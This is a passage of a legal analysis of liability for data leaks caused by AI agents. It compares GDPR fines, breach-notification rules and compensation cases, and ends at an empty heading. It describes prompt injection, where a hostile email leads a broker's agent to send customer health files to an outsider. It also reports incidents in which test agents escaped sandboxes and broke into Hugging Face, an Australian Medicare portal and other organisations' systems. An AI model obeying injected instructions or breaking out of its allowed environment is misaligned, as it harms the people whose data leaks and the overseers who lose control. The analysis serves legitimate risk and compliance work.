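The second case involved Facebook's "View As" feature, which showed users how their profile looked to someone else. In July 2017 Facebook added a video upload function that, when used with View As, gave the viewer a user token for the other person's account, a code that controls access to it. For two weeks in September 2018, attackers used scripts to exploit this flaw. They got into about 29 million accounts, roughly 3 million of them in Europe, according to teiss' *Irish DPC fines Meta €251m over 2018 data breach*.

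In December 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Meta €251 million, of which €240 million was for infringing Article 25 and €11 million was for an incomplete breach notification and poor records of the breach. PogoWasRight's *Ireland’s Data Protection Commission slapped Meta with a €251 million fine* quotes a news report that Meta was expected to appeal.

Neither fine was for infringing Article 32, the main security duty. That should worry the broker, because the DPC regulates it too. In the scraping case, nobody had to defeat an access control. The tools worked as Meta had designed them, but Meta should have prevented people from using them on such a scale. An agent that is allowed to open 40,000 files to answer one email has much the same fault. The broker wouldn't face a fine of hundreds of millions, though, because the GDPR's upper limits for large companies rise with turnover.

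### The ChatGPT bug of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, with no attacker involved, a bug in an open-source library that OpenAI used in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. For nine hours it also exposed some paying subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their card numbers.

South Korea's regulator, the PIPC, found that the bug had affected 687 Korean users. It said it was "difficult to see" negligence in OpenAI's protective measures, according to Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*. But Korean law then required companies to report a leak within 24 hours of finding it, according to Telangana Today's *South Korea* (2023). The PIPC fined OpenAI 3.6 million won (about $2,800) for missing that deadline and recommended improvements.

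The low fine reflects the finding on negligence more than general leniency. When the PIPC later found serious security failings at the retailer GS Retail, it imposed a fine of 12.8 billion won. In the same case, it fined GS Retail only 3 million won for reporting an additional leak late, which shows that fines in Korea can be thousands of times larger for poor security than for late reporting.

Italy's regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision of November 2024. Most of the case concerned how OpenAI had used personal data to train ChatGPT and what it had told people, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. But the Garante also alleged that OpenAI had infringed Article 33 by failing to notify it of the March 2023 bug.

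A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court decided only that the Garante lacked jurisdiction and never examined the alleged infringements. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the judgment, described it as overturning the substance of the decision. The court's full reasoning, published in May 2026, doesn't support that description. The Italian case is therefore weak authority on breach notification, because it doesn't settle whether OpenAI had to notify the Garante.

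### Capita's late response to an alert

More recently, the ICO fined the outsourcing company Capita for security failures. In March 2023 an employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. Capita's security system raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes, according to INCIBE's *The United Kingdom fines Capita £14 million due to the cyber incident*. But Capita took 58 hours to isolate the computer, against its own target of one hour. By then the attacker had moved to other parts of the network, and eventually took data on 6,656,037 people.

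The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) describes two failings. Capita hadn't done enough to stop an intruder from moving between systems and gaining greater privileges, and it hadn't responded effectively to alerts. The first failing had lasted since the GDPR took effect in 2018. Penetration tests had already found gaps, and Clifford Chance's *ICO fines Capita for UK GDPR infringements following March 2023 data breach* (2025) lists fixing such gaps as one of the main lessons of the case.

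The ICO first proposed fines totalling £45 million. Capita admitted liability, cited its improvements since the attack and its help for the people affected, and agreed not to appeal. The final fines totalled £14 million. The parent company paid £8 million as a controller, and a subsidiary that administers pensions paid £6 million as a processor, which is probably also the role of the broker's vendor.

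### Staff who paste data into chatbots

The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has dealt with a different kind of leak, in which an employee enters personal data into a chatbot. In *Caution* (2024), the AP said it had received several notifications of such breaches. According to Alston & Bird, one involved an employee of a telecoms company who had given a chatbot a file that included customers' addresses.

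The AP is concerned that the company offering the chatbot may gain unauthorised access to the data, which can be a personal data breach even without an attacker. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches* adds that the company may then train its models on the data, which could expose it to others. These were warnings, and the AP announced no fines with them. They still make it harder for the broker to argue that its own leak wasn't a breach, because a thief is a worse recipient than a software company. The warnings also apply quite directly to the claims handler who connects a work mailbox to an unapproved agent, since the vendor would receive customers' emails without the broker's authority.

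### The decisions compared

| Decision | What exposed the data | What counted most | Penalty | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TalkTalk (ICO, 2016) | SQL injection on old webpages | Well-known attack, available fix, no monitoring | £400,000 | Discount offered for early payment |
| Ticketmaster (ICO, 2020) | A supplier's altered chatbot | Known risk, sensitive page, ignored warnings | £1.25 million | Appeal withdrawn, fine paid |
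| Meta scraping (DPC, 2022) | Search and contact tools | Design and default settings | €265 million | Order to make changes |
| ChatGPT bug (PIPC, 2023) | A bug in an open-source library | Late report, but no clear negligence | 3.6 million won | Recommendations for improvement |
| Meta "View As" (DPC, 2024) | Two features that combined badly | Design, then incomplete notification and records | €251 million | Meta expected to appeal |
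| ChatGPT (Garante, 2024) | The same bug, among other issues | Mostly training data and transparency | €15 million | Annulled for lack of jurisdiction |
| Capita (ICO, 2025) | A malicious file and a weak network | Known gaps, slow response to an alert | £14 million | Settled without appeal |

Regulators seldom publish a decision when they find little wrong, so these cases are weak evidence of how often a leak leads to a fine. They are more useful for seeing which excuses regulators accept.

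### Was the weakness known?

The ChatGPT bug is the only case here in which a regulator examined a company's security and found no clear negligence. A plausible explanation is that OpenAI had no particular reason to suspect the library involved. The attacks on TalkTalk and Ticketmaster, by contrast, were of types that had already been described publicly.

A deployer today is in at least as weak a position as Ticketmaster was. The ICO expected Ticketmaster to know about a risk described in blog posts and on a programmers' forum, whereas the NCSC and the AEPD have both published warnings about prompt injection. Showing that nobody had seen this particular hostile email before wouldn't help the broker either. Ticketmaster made a similar argument about the attack it suffered, and the ICO replied that the attack was "not novel in type".

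The ICO said that it must avoid hindsight and should look at risks that a company knew of or could reasonably have identified. This approach could protect a deployer if an ordinary bug in its vendor's software showed one customer's files to another. It would give little protection for a leak caused by prompt injection, because any deployer can read about that risk before buying an agent.

### Was there a standard remedy?

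The biggest difference between TalkTalk's case and the broker's is whether a fix was available. The ICO could name defences against SQL injection and a specific fix that TalkTalk had not installed. Prompt injection has no such fix, so the broker could argue that it never had the choice of installing one.

The Ticketmaster case weakens that defence, which would be good if TalkTalk were the only precedent. The ICO didn't ask Ticketmaster for a complete remedy. It considered subresource integrity an appropriate measure even though, by Ticketmaster's own account, only somewhat more than half of its customers would have benefited. If Ticketmaster couldn't use it, the ICO expected the company to show why and to show that it had considered alternatives. On this reasoning, a deployer that can't prevent prompt injection would still have to use the partial measures that exist, such as a list of approved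 outside addresses, or explain what it did instead.

The ICO's other point, that Ticketmaster could have left the chatbot off the payment page, is even harder for the broker to answer, because the broker could have kept health notes away from its agent about as easily. The comparison doesn't hold for data the agent needs, such as the policy a customer is asking about, because Ticketmaster didn't need a chatbot to take payments. In none of these decisions did a regulator weigh the usefulness of a system against a risk that nobody can remove, so the question is still fairly open for a deployer that has carefully limited its agent. That deployer could cite the ICO's statement that the GDPR doesn't prevent companies from using outside scripts, as long as they assess the risks and put controls in place.

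TalkTalk remains a good precedent for ordinary neglect. A deployer that ran an agent on an outdated model with the vendor's safeguards switched off would have ignored available improvements, even if they wouldn't have stopped every attack.

### Reliance on a supplier

Ticketmaster had a contract, certificates and repeated assurances from Inbenta. The ICO called it negligent to presume, without adequate oversight or technical measures, that the supplier would provide good enough security. It also noted that Ticketmaster had completed security checks on Inbenta only in 2013 and in 2018, when the attack was already under way. Given this decision, the broker can't expect a vendor's brochure or certificate to help its defence much.

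Ticketmaster controlled its own payment page and could have made browsers check the script, but the broker's agent runs on the vendor's servers, so the broker couldn't have added a filter itself. A fair regulator would probably count this in the broker's favour when judging the filters, but not when judging what the agent could access, since the broker chose which files to connect.

In the Capita case, the ICO fined the parent company as a controller and its pensions subsidiary as a processor for the same weaknesses. An agent vendor that sold one badly designed product to hundreds of brokers could likewise face its own fine under Article 32.

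OpenAI also relied on third-party code, and the PIPC didn't treat that as negligence. The two decisions were made under different countries' laws, but they are easy enough to reconcile. The library was a routine component with an unknown bug, whereas Ticketmaster had put a supplier's script where experts had warned against putting one. An agent that reads mail from strangers and can open health notes is much closer to Ticketmaster's situation.

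### Speed of detection

Slow detection made matters worse for Ticketmaster, TalkTalk and Capita. Ticketmaster received warnings but looked in the wrong place. Capita's own system raised an alert, but nobody acted on it for more than two days. The broker compares well with both because it had no warning until the vendor's message on day 19 and then switched off the agent at once.

The TalkTalk case is less favourable to the broker. TalkTalk also knew of no warning, but the ICO held that against the company because it would have noticed the two earlier attacks if it had monitored its webpages. If someone had tried and failed several times to attack the broker's agent before succeeding, the DPC could ask why nobody was watching for those attempts.

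Prompt injection is harder to notice than the attacks in these cases. Stolen card numbers soon lead to fraud, which banks can trace to one shop, but stolen health notes may never lead to anything that victims can connect to the broker. A regulator would probably expect the deployer to keep better logs, since nobody else will report the leak, though it might instead excuse the deployer for taking longer to notice. A deployer could also easily copy Ticketmaster's final test by sending the agent a harmless email that asks it to contact an outside address and watching whether it does.

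The ICO dropped its finding that Ticketmaster had notified it too late, but still treated the weeks of unheeded warnings as part of the security failure. A deployer that ignores a warning therefore risks a penalty for poor security even if it persuades the regulator that the 72-hour notification period hadn't started. In the Twitter case, the DPC was stricter about when a company counts as aware of a breach.

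## How have authorities responded to incidents involving AI agents?

None of the software in those decisions was an AI agent. Since July 2026, authorities in the United States, Australia and Spain have had to respond to incidents that did involve agents. In nearly all of them, an agent broke into someone else's system, whereas the broker's agent worked inside the broker's own systems and gave data away. A stranger can end up with personal data either way, but the companies involved have different duties, so the response to the break-ins is only partial evidence of how the DPC would treat the broker.

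### Leaks caused by prompt injection

A brief search of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no breach notification, investigation, fine or lawsuit resulting from a prompt injection leak. Some may well exist, since regulators seldom publish the notifications they receive and a deployer might have reported such a leak as phishing. Most of the publicly known leaks, including EchoLeak, were researchers' demonstrations, with no known theft of customer data.

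Investigations are also slow. The ICO took about two years to fine Ticketmaster and more than two to fine Capita, and the DPC took over six years to conclude its case on Facebook's "View As" flaw. If a regulator had opened a case in 2025 about an agent that leaked customer files, the case could easily still be open. The lack of fines doesn't show that regulators tolerate these leaks, though a deployer's lawyer can truthfully say there is no known precedent.

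In October, Spain's AEPD issued further advice, urging people who use AI agents to set "clear limits", avoid giving agents permanent authorisations, and review their memory and history, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026). This was advice to users and not a ruling on anyone's security, but it warned against the sort of standing permission that let the broker's agent search 40,000 files.

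### Two cases that only look similar

Incidents reported as "AI data breaches" do not necessarily give regulators experience with manipulated agents. *Singapore's First AI Data Breach Exposes 95,000 Emails* (Jungco, 2026) describes a leak of over 95,000 customer emails, which followed the release of AI-written code that nobody had tested adequately. The cause was faulty software, and it matters little for the law whether a person or a model wrote it. The March 2023 ChatGPT bug is a closer comparison than the broker's leak.

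The thefts involving Salesloft, an American software company, are easier to confuse with prompt injection. Salesloft sold Drift, an AI chat product that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Many businesses connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. In August 2025 thieves copied data from hundreds of these businesses' Salesforce accounts. Salesloft notified its customers, and some of them, including the security companies Cloudflare and Zscaler, then told their own customers.

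The thieves, however, had stolen the access tokens that let Drift into its customers' accounts, and they used them directly. They did not trick the chatbot, so training the model to ignore hostile text would not have helped.

A business that lost personal data this way would have much the same duty to notify as the broker, since a stranger obtained the data in both cases, but the security questions would differ. A regulator would ask Salesloft how it stored the tokens, and its customers how much of their data each token could open. The second question applies to the broker too, because someone who stole the key its vendor uses to reach the customer files could copy all 40,000 without emailing the agent. A prompt injection filter would not prevent that theft, whereas limiting what the agent's account can open protects against both attacks.

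### The breach notified in Spain

On 14 September 2026 the AEPD announced that it had received its first notification of a breach in which the attacker had apparently used an AI agent. According to *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, a blog post by the agency's deputy director, Francisco Pérez Bes, the agent looked for weaknesses, logged in and then found a flaw in the application that let it change personal data and open invoices. The AEPD named neither the organisation nor the language model.

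Pérez Bes cautioned that the facts come from the affected organisation's own notification and that the AEPD still has to analyse them. Pérez Bes also said that the use of a particular model doesn't mean that the model or its provider was compromised, or that the model was designed for attacks. One notification can't establish a trend, Pérez Bes added, but it is a significant sign that such attacks are no longer just a theoretical risk.

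In the case reported by Markovic (2026) in *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, the AEPD considers it important that a third party used the agent as an instrument. Markovic writes that the agent was "acting on its own", which is true of some of the steps. The agent belonged to, or at least worked for, the attacker, and the victim notified the regulator as it would have after an attack by a human hacker. The case is therefore no precedent for a deployer whose own agent is the weak point.

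The AEPD's post is still of some use against the argument that the broker's leak was not a breach because its agent had a valid login. The attacking agent in Spain also logged in successfully, and the AEPD does not suggest in its post that this kept the incident from being a breach. This support is fairly weak, because an outsider used that login and a blog post isn't a decision.

The Spanish case is also a reminder that Article 4(12) covers the alteration of personal data as well as its disclosure. If the broker had let its agent edit policy records, an injected instruction could have changed a customer's address or bank details. The broker would then have had to check its records for changes, work out what data had leaked, and report both to the DPC.

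Constantin (2026), in *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent*, reports that Pérez Bes also said risk analyses should explicitly cover attacks that use AI, because a generic mention of malware, phishing or unauthorised access is not enough. He said organisations should also check whether procedures designed for manual attacks are fast enough, and pay more attention to identities and credentials. The AEPD was writing about attackers' agents, but it seems unlikely to accept a generic mention of phishing as an assessment of prompt injection, which it had already listed as a threat in February. A broker whose risk assessment dates from before it bought the agent should expect a question about this.

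### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. OpenAI had not told the agents to attack another company. OpenAI said they inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test.

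Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test. OpenAI announced its part on 21 July, when it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

If OpenAI's agents had taken personal data, Hugging Face might have had a duty to notify people. Breach notification statutes generally apply to the business that owns the data, and they place a further duty on any company that holds data for that business. OpenAI was neither, so these statutes gave it no clear duty to tell Hugging Face what its agents had done, even though it knew more about that than anyone else, or was at least in the best position to find out.

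A separate California law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to KQED, the requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. So OpenAI didn't have to report the intrusion under that law either. Any report would have gone to the state and not to the public.

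The broker's leak would also fall outside that law, because the broker doesn't develop models and a leak of health notes is far from catastrophic. Prompt injection leaks therefore still fall under the older breach statutes, which cover such leaks reasonably well.

### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states sent OpenAI a letter asking for information because they had received no notification from the company. Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) says that the company may have violated state and federal laws, "including consumer protection and data-privacy statutes", but does not name a specific law. The coalition asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers, and halt the tests that led to the hack until it could show that it could run them safely.

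Alabama, one of the 15 states, followed with a subpoena (a legal demand for documents), announced on 24 August. Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls the incident a "massive artificial intelligence data breach" in its full title, but the law it names is the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. It doesn't mention Alabama's breach notification statute, with its narrower tests of acquisition and likely harm.

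Members of a US Senate subcommittee also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with questions about the breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

California went furthest, as its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI and then sued it on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's ban on unfair competition and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

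Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while knowing that the models behaved unpredictably and that its safeguards were inadequate. According to the complaint, the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

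OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to OpenAI's published technical reports and stronger safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations or OpenAI's response.

Some of Bonta's reasoning could be used against a company whose agent leaked data through prompt injection. Suppose an American mortgage broker tells its customers that their files are secure, then gives an agent access to every file, an inbox that strangers can write to, and an unrestricted way to send data out. A state attorney general could call that promise deceptive without having to show that the leak met the breach statute's definition or involved the types of data the statute lists. Bonta also calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". Given the many public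 warnings about prompt injection, the broker would find it hard to deny that an attack on its agent was too.

Other parts of the case don't apply well to the mortgage broker. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure how well its models could hack, while the broker would itself be the target of a criminal. Public nuisance also seems a poor fit for a leak that harms only one company's customers.

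The complaint also shows how little an American authority may learn without a duty to report. Bonta says that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. The DPC would be in a stronger position with the broker, because Article 33 obliges the broker to keep a record of the breach that the regulator can check, and failing to keep one would be a second infringement.

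### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's services, about the access 84 days later, on 10 September (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). The government revealed that the agent had opened both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

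The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to Altman about the late disclosure and described the hack in a speech at the United Nations. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, adds that the agent may have compromised three other government systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) refers to emails and texts that revealed delays and worries in Canberra as well.

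The 84-day delay probably did not break Australia's notification rules, despite the anger it caused. Those rules apply to the organisation that holds the personal information, which was Services Australia, and it could not assess a breach it did not know about. If it first suspected one on 10 September, it had to take all reasonable steps to finish its assessment by about 10 October. OpenAI held nothing on Medicare's behalf, so the rules probably did not require it to warn anyone.

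Services Australia may not have had to notify the public either. Australian law requires notification only when a breach is likely to cause serious harm, and OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient or client records. If the files contained only totals, there was probably no notifiable breach. But detailed statistics can occasionally identify people, such as when a table shows a single patient with a rare condition in a small town. OpenAI also conducted the review itself, so Services Australia would have needed to check the findings against the portal's records. The Australian privacy regulator doesn't appear to have said publicly how the rules apply to the incident.

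The consequences so far have been mostly political. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of the Australian Parliament in October and described new internal measures. Kwon was appearing before a parliamentary committee on AI, and Anthropic also appeared.

Unlike Services Australia, an Australian insurer whose agent leaked health notes to an attacker would hold the data itself, and there would be named patients to notify. It would therefore have to complete the assessment that Services Australia could begin only in September. Such an insurer can learn from the Medicare incident that ministers care a great deal about late disclosure, but almost nothing about how the regulator would judge its security.

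### Anthropic's three organisations

Around the time of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Markovic reports that this happened during Anthropic's own cybersecurity evaluations, after a misconfiguration left the test environment connected to the open internet.

The 15 states' letter, Alabama's subpoena and California's lawsuit all concern OpenAI alone. That gives some support to Pusateri's complaint that the company is being singled out, although Bonta's case also rests on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, the signs that OpenAI allegedly missed and the way it answered the subpoenas. The focus on OpenAI also makes it harder to infer a general standard from the American response, because attorneys general choose their cases, and a lawsuit against one well-known developer doesn't show what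 they would do about a small deployer.

KQED notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers to have publicly disclosed failures of this kind, and that others may have had failures they haven't disclosed. Prompt injection leaks may also go unreported, despite the legal duty to report them, because the deployer may never discover them.

### Who has to warn the organisation that lost the data

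If the GDPR applied to each type of incident and personal data were involved, the duties would be as follows:

| Incident | Who must notify the regulator, unless a risk is unlikely | Who must warn that organisation |
|---|---|---|
| An agent follows a hostile email and leaks its deployer's files | The deployer | The agent vendor, if it is a processor |
| A thief uses keys stolen from a vendor, as with Drift | Each customer whose data leaked | The vendor, if it is a processor |
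| An attacker's agent breaks in, as in Spain | The organisation attacked | Nobody |
| A developer's test agent breaks in, as at Hugging Face | The organisation attacked | Nobody |

Article 33 binds controllers and processors, and a developer whose test agent breaks into a stranger's database is normally neither a controller nor a processor of the data in it. The developer may have good reasons to notify the victim, such as protecting its own reputation and avoiding a lawsuit, but Article 33 doesn't require it to. The Medicare incident suggests that a developer can take months to act on such reasons.

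The broker has more legal protection than Services Australia had, because its vendor must alert it without undue delay, but it is less able to detect a leak itself than Hugging Face was. Hugging Face noticed an intruder on its own systems and stopped the attack before OpenAI knew about it. The broker's agent is authorized to open the files it leaks, and the outbound requests leave from the vendor's servers, so the broker may see nothing unusual and has to depend on the vendor to spot the leak. The vendor may miss it too, since even OpenAI, which has far more resources than most agent vendors, says it learned from Hugging Face what its own agents had done.

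## Can people whose data leaked claim compensation?

Fines go to the state, so the broker's 1,200 customers would have to claim compensation from the broker or its vendor, mainly under Article 82 of the GDPR. That article gives a right to compensation to anyone who suffers "material or non-material damage" from an infringement. Few customers would have material damage at first, which includes money lost to fraud, so most would claim for non-material damage, such as anxiety about who has their health notes.

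### What Article 82 requires

The European Court of Justice's *Österreichische Post* (2023) sets three conditions for compensation: an infringement of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between them. The Austrian postal company had used statistics to infer that a man probably favoured a certain political party. It didn't share this inference with anyone, but he was offended and asked for €1,000. The Court held that an infringement alone doesn't entitle anyone to compensation. It also rejected an Austrian rule that damage must reach a certain level of seriousness to count. National courts decide the amount under their own rules. They must compensate the actual damage in full but need not award punitive damages.

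If the broker proves that its security was appropriate, its customers therefore have no claim over the leak itself, however upset they are. If its security was inadequate, even mild distress can be enough for a claim.

In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the case about Bulgaria's hacked tax agency, the claimant feared that someone might use her data to blackmail, assault or even kidnap her. The European Court of Justice held that fear of misuse can itself be damage, even if no misuse has happened, but a national court must check that the fear is well founded. Six weeks later it applied a limit in the case of the German electronics shop, where staff had recovered the buyer's paperwork within half an hour from another customer who never noticed having it. The Court held that a "purely hypothetical" risk of misuse does not justify compensation. In a September 2025 case against the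 German bank Quirin Privatbank, the Court added that annoyance can also be damage, if the claimant proves it.

### Loss of control in Germany

Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in November 2024, in a case about the scraping of Facebook users' data. It held that losing control of one's data is damage in itself, even if the data hasn't been misused and the person doesn't fear that it will be. The German consumer federation vzbv, which has brought a collective action against Meta, says that being affected by the leak is now enough for compensation.

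The sums are small. In a German case over scraped Facebook data, the claimant asked for €1,000 (Insurance Journal, *Facebook Users Affected by Data Breach Eligible for Compensation*, 2024). A court in Bonn awarded €250, but an appeal court in Cologne dismissed the claim entirely (2B Advice, *Facebook scraping*, 2024). The Federal Court of Justice then suggested about €100 and sent the case back to Cologne. It saw compensation as neither a deterrent nor a punishment, so several infringements don't raise the sum (Heuking, 2024).

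The law firm Noerr stresses that the court tailored the €100 figure to a case about phone numbers, and that few decisions give guidance on other amounts. A note about a back operation is more private than a phone number, so the broker's customers could reasonably ask for more. Irish courts would set the amount and aren't bound by the German figure.

### The Sussex police officers

English courts have been more cautious. In 2019 the pension administrator Paymaster posted more than 750 Sussex police officers' benefit statements to out-of-date addresses. Each statement included a date of birth, national insurance number and salary. The High Court struck out all but 14 of the claims because the other officers couldn't show that anyone had opened their envelopes.

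In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), the Court of Appeal reversed that decision. An officer doesn't have to prove disclosure to show an infringement, since sending a statement to the wrong address is already processing. The damage doesn't have to reach a threshold of seriousness either. But the officer must have had an objectively reasonable basis for fearing that someone would read the statement and that misuse would follow. The court thought the chances of either were generally remote, because most people don't open a stranger's letter marked "Private and Confidential". Only 37 of those affected had accepted an offer of free fraud protection, and nearly six years later there was no evidence of misuse. The court sent the claims back for a judge to examine individually.

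The broker's customers have a much better case than most of these officers. An officer's former house probably has an ordinary family living in it, whereas the person who planted the hostile email was trying to get customer files. But the officers had dropped their claim for loss of control itself, because the UK Supreme Court had rejected such claims under the previous data protection statute. An English claimant therefore can't safely rely on loss of control alone.

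Paymaster, which trades as Equiniti, has appealed. It argued that trivial breaches cannot attract compensation, according to Law360's *Equiniti Says Police Data Claims Too Trivial To Merit Damages*. The UK Supreme Court's page on the appeal, *Michael Farley and 431 others v Paymaster (1836) Limited*, lists a hearing on 7 and 8 October 2026 but no judgment. *Businesses could face flood of 'trivial' compensation claims over GDPR worries* (Harris-Davison, 2026) describes the fear that a ruling for the officers would bring a "raft" of claims. A threshold of seriousness would probably matter less to people whose health notes went to an attacker than to people whose post was misdelivered.

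Another English case may soon be more useful to the broker. Crane (2026), in *Group data breach trial underway in High Court*, reports on a seven-day trial of a group claim under the UK GDPR. The claim follows a 2023 attack in which the criminal group Cl0p used a software vulnerability to target thousands of organisations. A judgment could show how an English court treats claimants' fear when a known criminal group was behind the attack.

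### Standing in American federal courts

US federal courts hear a claim only if the claimant has suffered a concrete harm, a requirement called standing. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court applied it to 8,185 people whom a credit bureau had wrongly flagged as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The 1,853 people whose reports the bureau had sent to outside businesses could sue for damages over the alerts. The other 6,332 couldn't, because the false alerts had stayed in the bureau's files. The Court held that a risk of future harm alone doesn't support a claim for damages, though it left open whether distress about that risk might.

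In TransUnion v. Ramirez, the US Supreme Court held that 1,853 people had standing to seek damages because misleading credit reports about them had been sent to third parties, while 6,332 others whose reports were not sent lacked standing. Customers whose health notes reached the attacker resemble the first group. Customers whose files the agent opened but never sent are closer to the second. The vendor's logs don't show which customers belong in which group. A customer who can't tell might fail in a US federal court but still succeed in an Irish court if they have a well-founded fear that their data will be misused.

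The rule doesn't bind state courts, where the 150 Californians' case would probably be heard. A class action under state law normally needs more than $5 million at stake to go to federal court, and theirs would be worth far less.

### California's fixed sums

Section 1798.150 of California's Civil Code, part of the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), lets people claim a sum within a set range without proving a financial loss. LegalFix's *Section 1798.150* (2019) gives the original range as $100 to $750 per consumer per incident, or actual damages if they were higher. The state adjusts these amounts for inflation every two years, and the next adjustment is due in January 2027. The maximum has been $799 since January 2025, according to Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (2024). Applying the same 6.5% increase to the minimum gives $107.

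The claim covers much the same unencrypted data as California's breach notification statute, including names with health notes. Under Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021), the claimant must show "unauthorized access and exfiltration, theft, or disclosure" that resulted from the business's failure to maintain reasonable security. The section doesn't allow claims for other violations, so customers couldn't use it to sue over a late notification (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

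A customer normally has to give the business 30 days' notice before claiming the fixed sum, and the business can avoid paying if it cures the violation in that time. Better security after a breach doesn't count as a cure for that breach, so the broker couldn't avoid paying by switching off its agent.

The CCPA may not apply to the broker anyway. It covers businesses with annual revenue above $26.625 million, and its two other tests mostly cover companies that trade in personal data. If the broker earns an average of €200 from each of its 40,000 customers, its revenue is €8 million. The 150 Californians would then have no claim under section 1798.150, but they could still use Article 82.

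### What the leak could cost

The table below gives a rough range for each system, on these assumptions:

- One system covers all 1,200 customers, and the defendant is large enough for the CCPA to apply.
- The court finds that inadequate security caused the leak, and treats the leak as one incident.
- Every claimant proves whatever damage the system requires, and none has lost money.
- Legal costs are left out.

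| Basis for the sum | Per person | If 60 claim | If all 1,200 claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, low: the German figure for phone numbers | €100 | €6,000 | €120,000 |
| GDPR, high: what the Facebook claimant asked for | €1,000 | €60,000 | €1.2 million |
| UK, low: a 2022 award for "very modest" distress | £250 | £15,000 | £300,000 |
| UK, high: what the police officers asked for | £1,250 | £75,000 | £1.5 million |
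| California, minimum | $107 | $6,420 | $128,400 |
| California, maximum | $799 | $47,940 | $958,800 |

The high European and British figures are amounts claimants sought, not court awards, and the £1,250 also covered a separate claim for misuse of private information. The table includes them because a leak of health notes should bring more compensation than a leak of phone numbers, and there is no good precedent for how much more. For the 150 actual Californians, the fixed sums would total between $16,050 and $119,850 if the statute applied.

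The number of claimants matters as much as the sum. The figure of 60 assumes that 5% of the customers would claim, which is only a guess. In the Paymaster case 474 people sued, about 63% of those affected, but they were colleagues who could easily organise. An American class action usually includes everyone who doesn't opt out, so the last column is more realistic for California.

### Did any data leave, and whose?

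Those totals assume that the customers can prove their case, which may be difficult when the vendor's logs record the requests but not their content. Nobody in the German case disputed that Facebook users' data had leaked. Taylor Wessing (2024) points out that other incidents are less clear, since data can sit on an unsecured server without anyone downloading it, and then there may be no loss of control. The customers here have to prove their damage, and the timing of the agent's requests is good circumstantial evidence for them.

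Proving whose data leaked could be much harder. Suppose the length of the requests shows that they carried at most 400 of the 1,200 files. Each customer then has at most a one in three chance of being a victim. A court that applies the "more likely than not" standard would have to reject every claim for loss of control, even though up to 400 of them are valid.

A claim for fear avoids this problem, because a one in three chance that a criminal has your health notes is more than hypothetical. The Court of Appeal also held that judges must assess a fear by what the person knew or should have known at the time. A customer who learns a year later that the file never leaked could therefore still have a claim for the fear they felt during that year.

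The broker's own letter would help its customers too. Article 34 requires the letter only if a high risk is likely, so the broker could hardly tell a court afterwards that there was nothing to fear. (If it had written to all 40,000 customers on day 19, the other 38,800 might have claimed for five days of worry. They would probably get little or nothing, and the Court of Appeal suggested that fleeting annoyance may not be damage at all.)

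### Would a better defence have stopped it?

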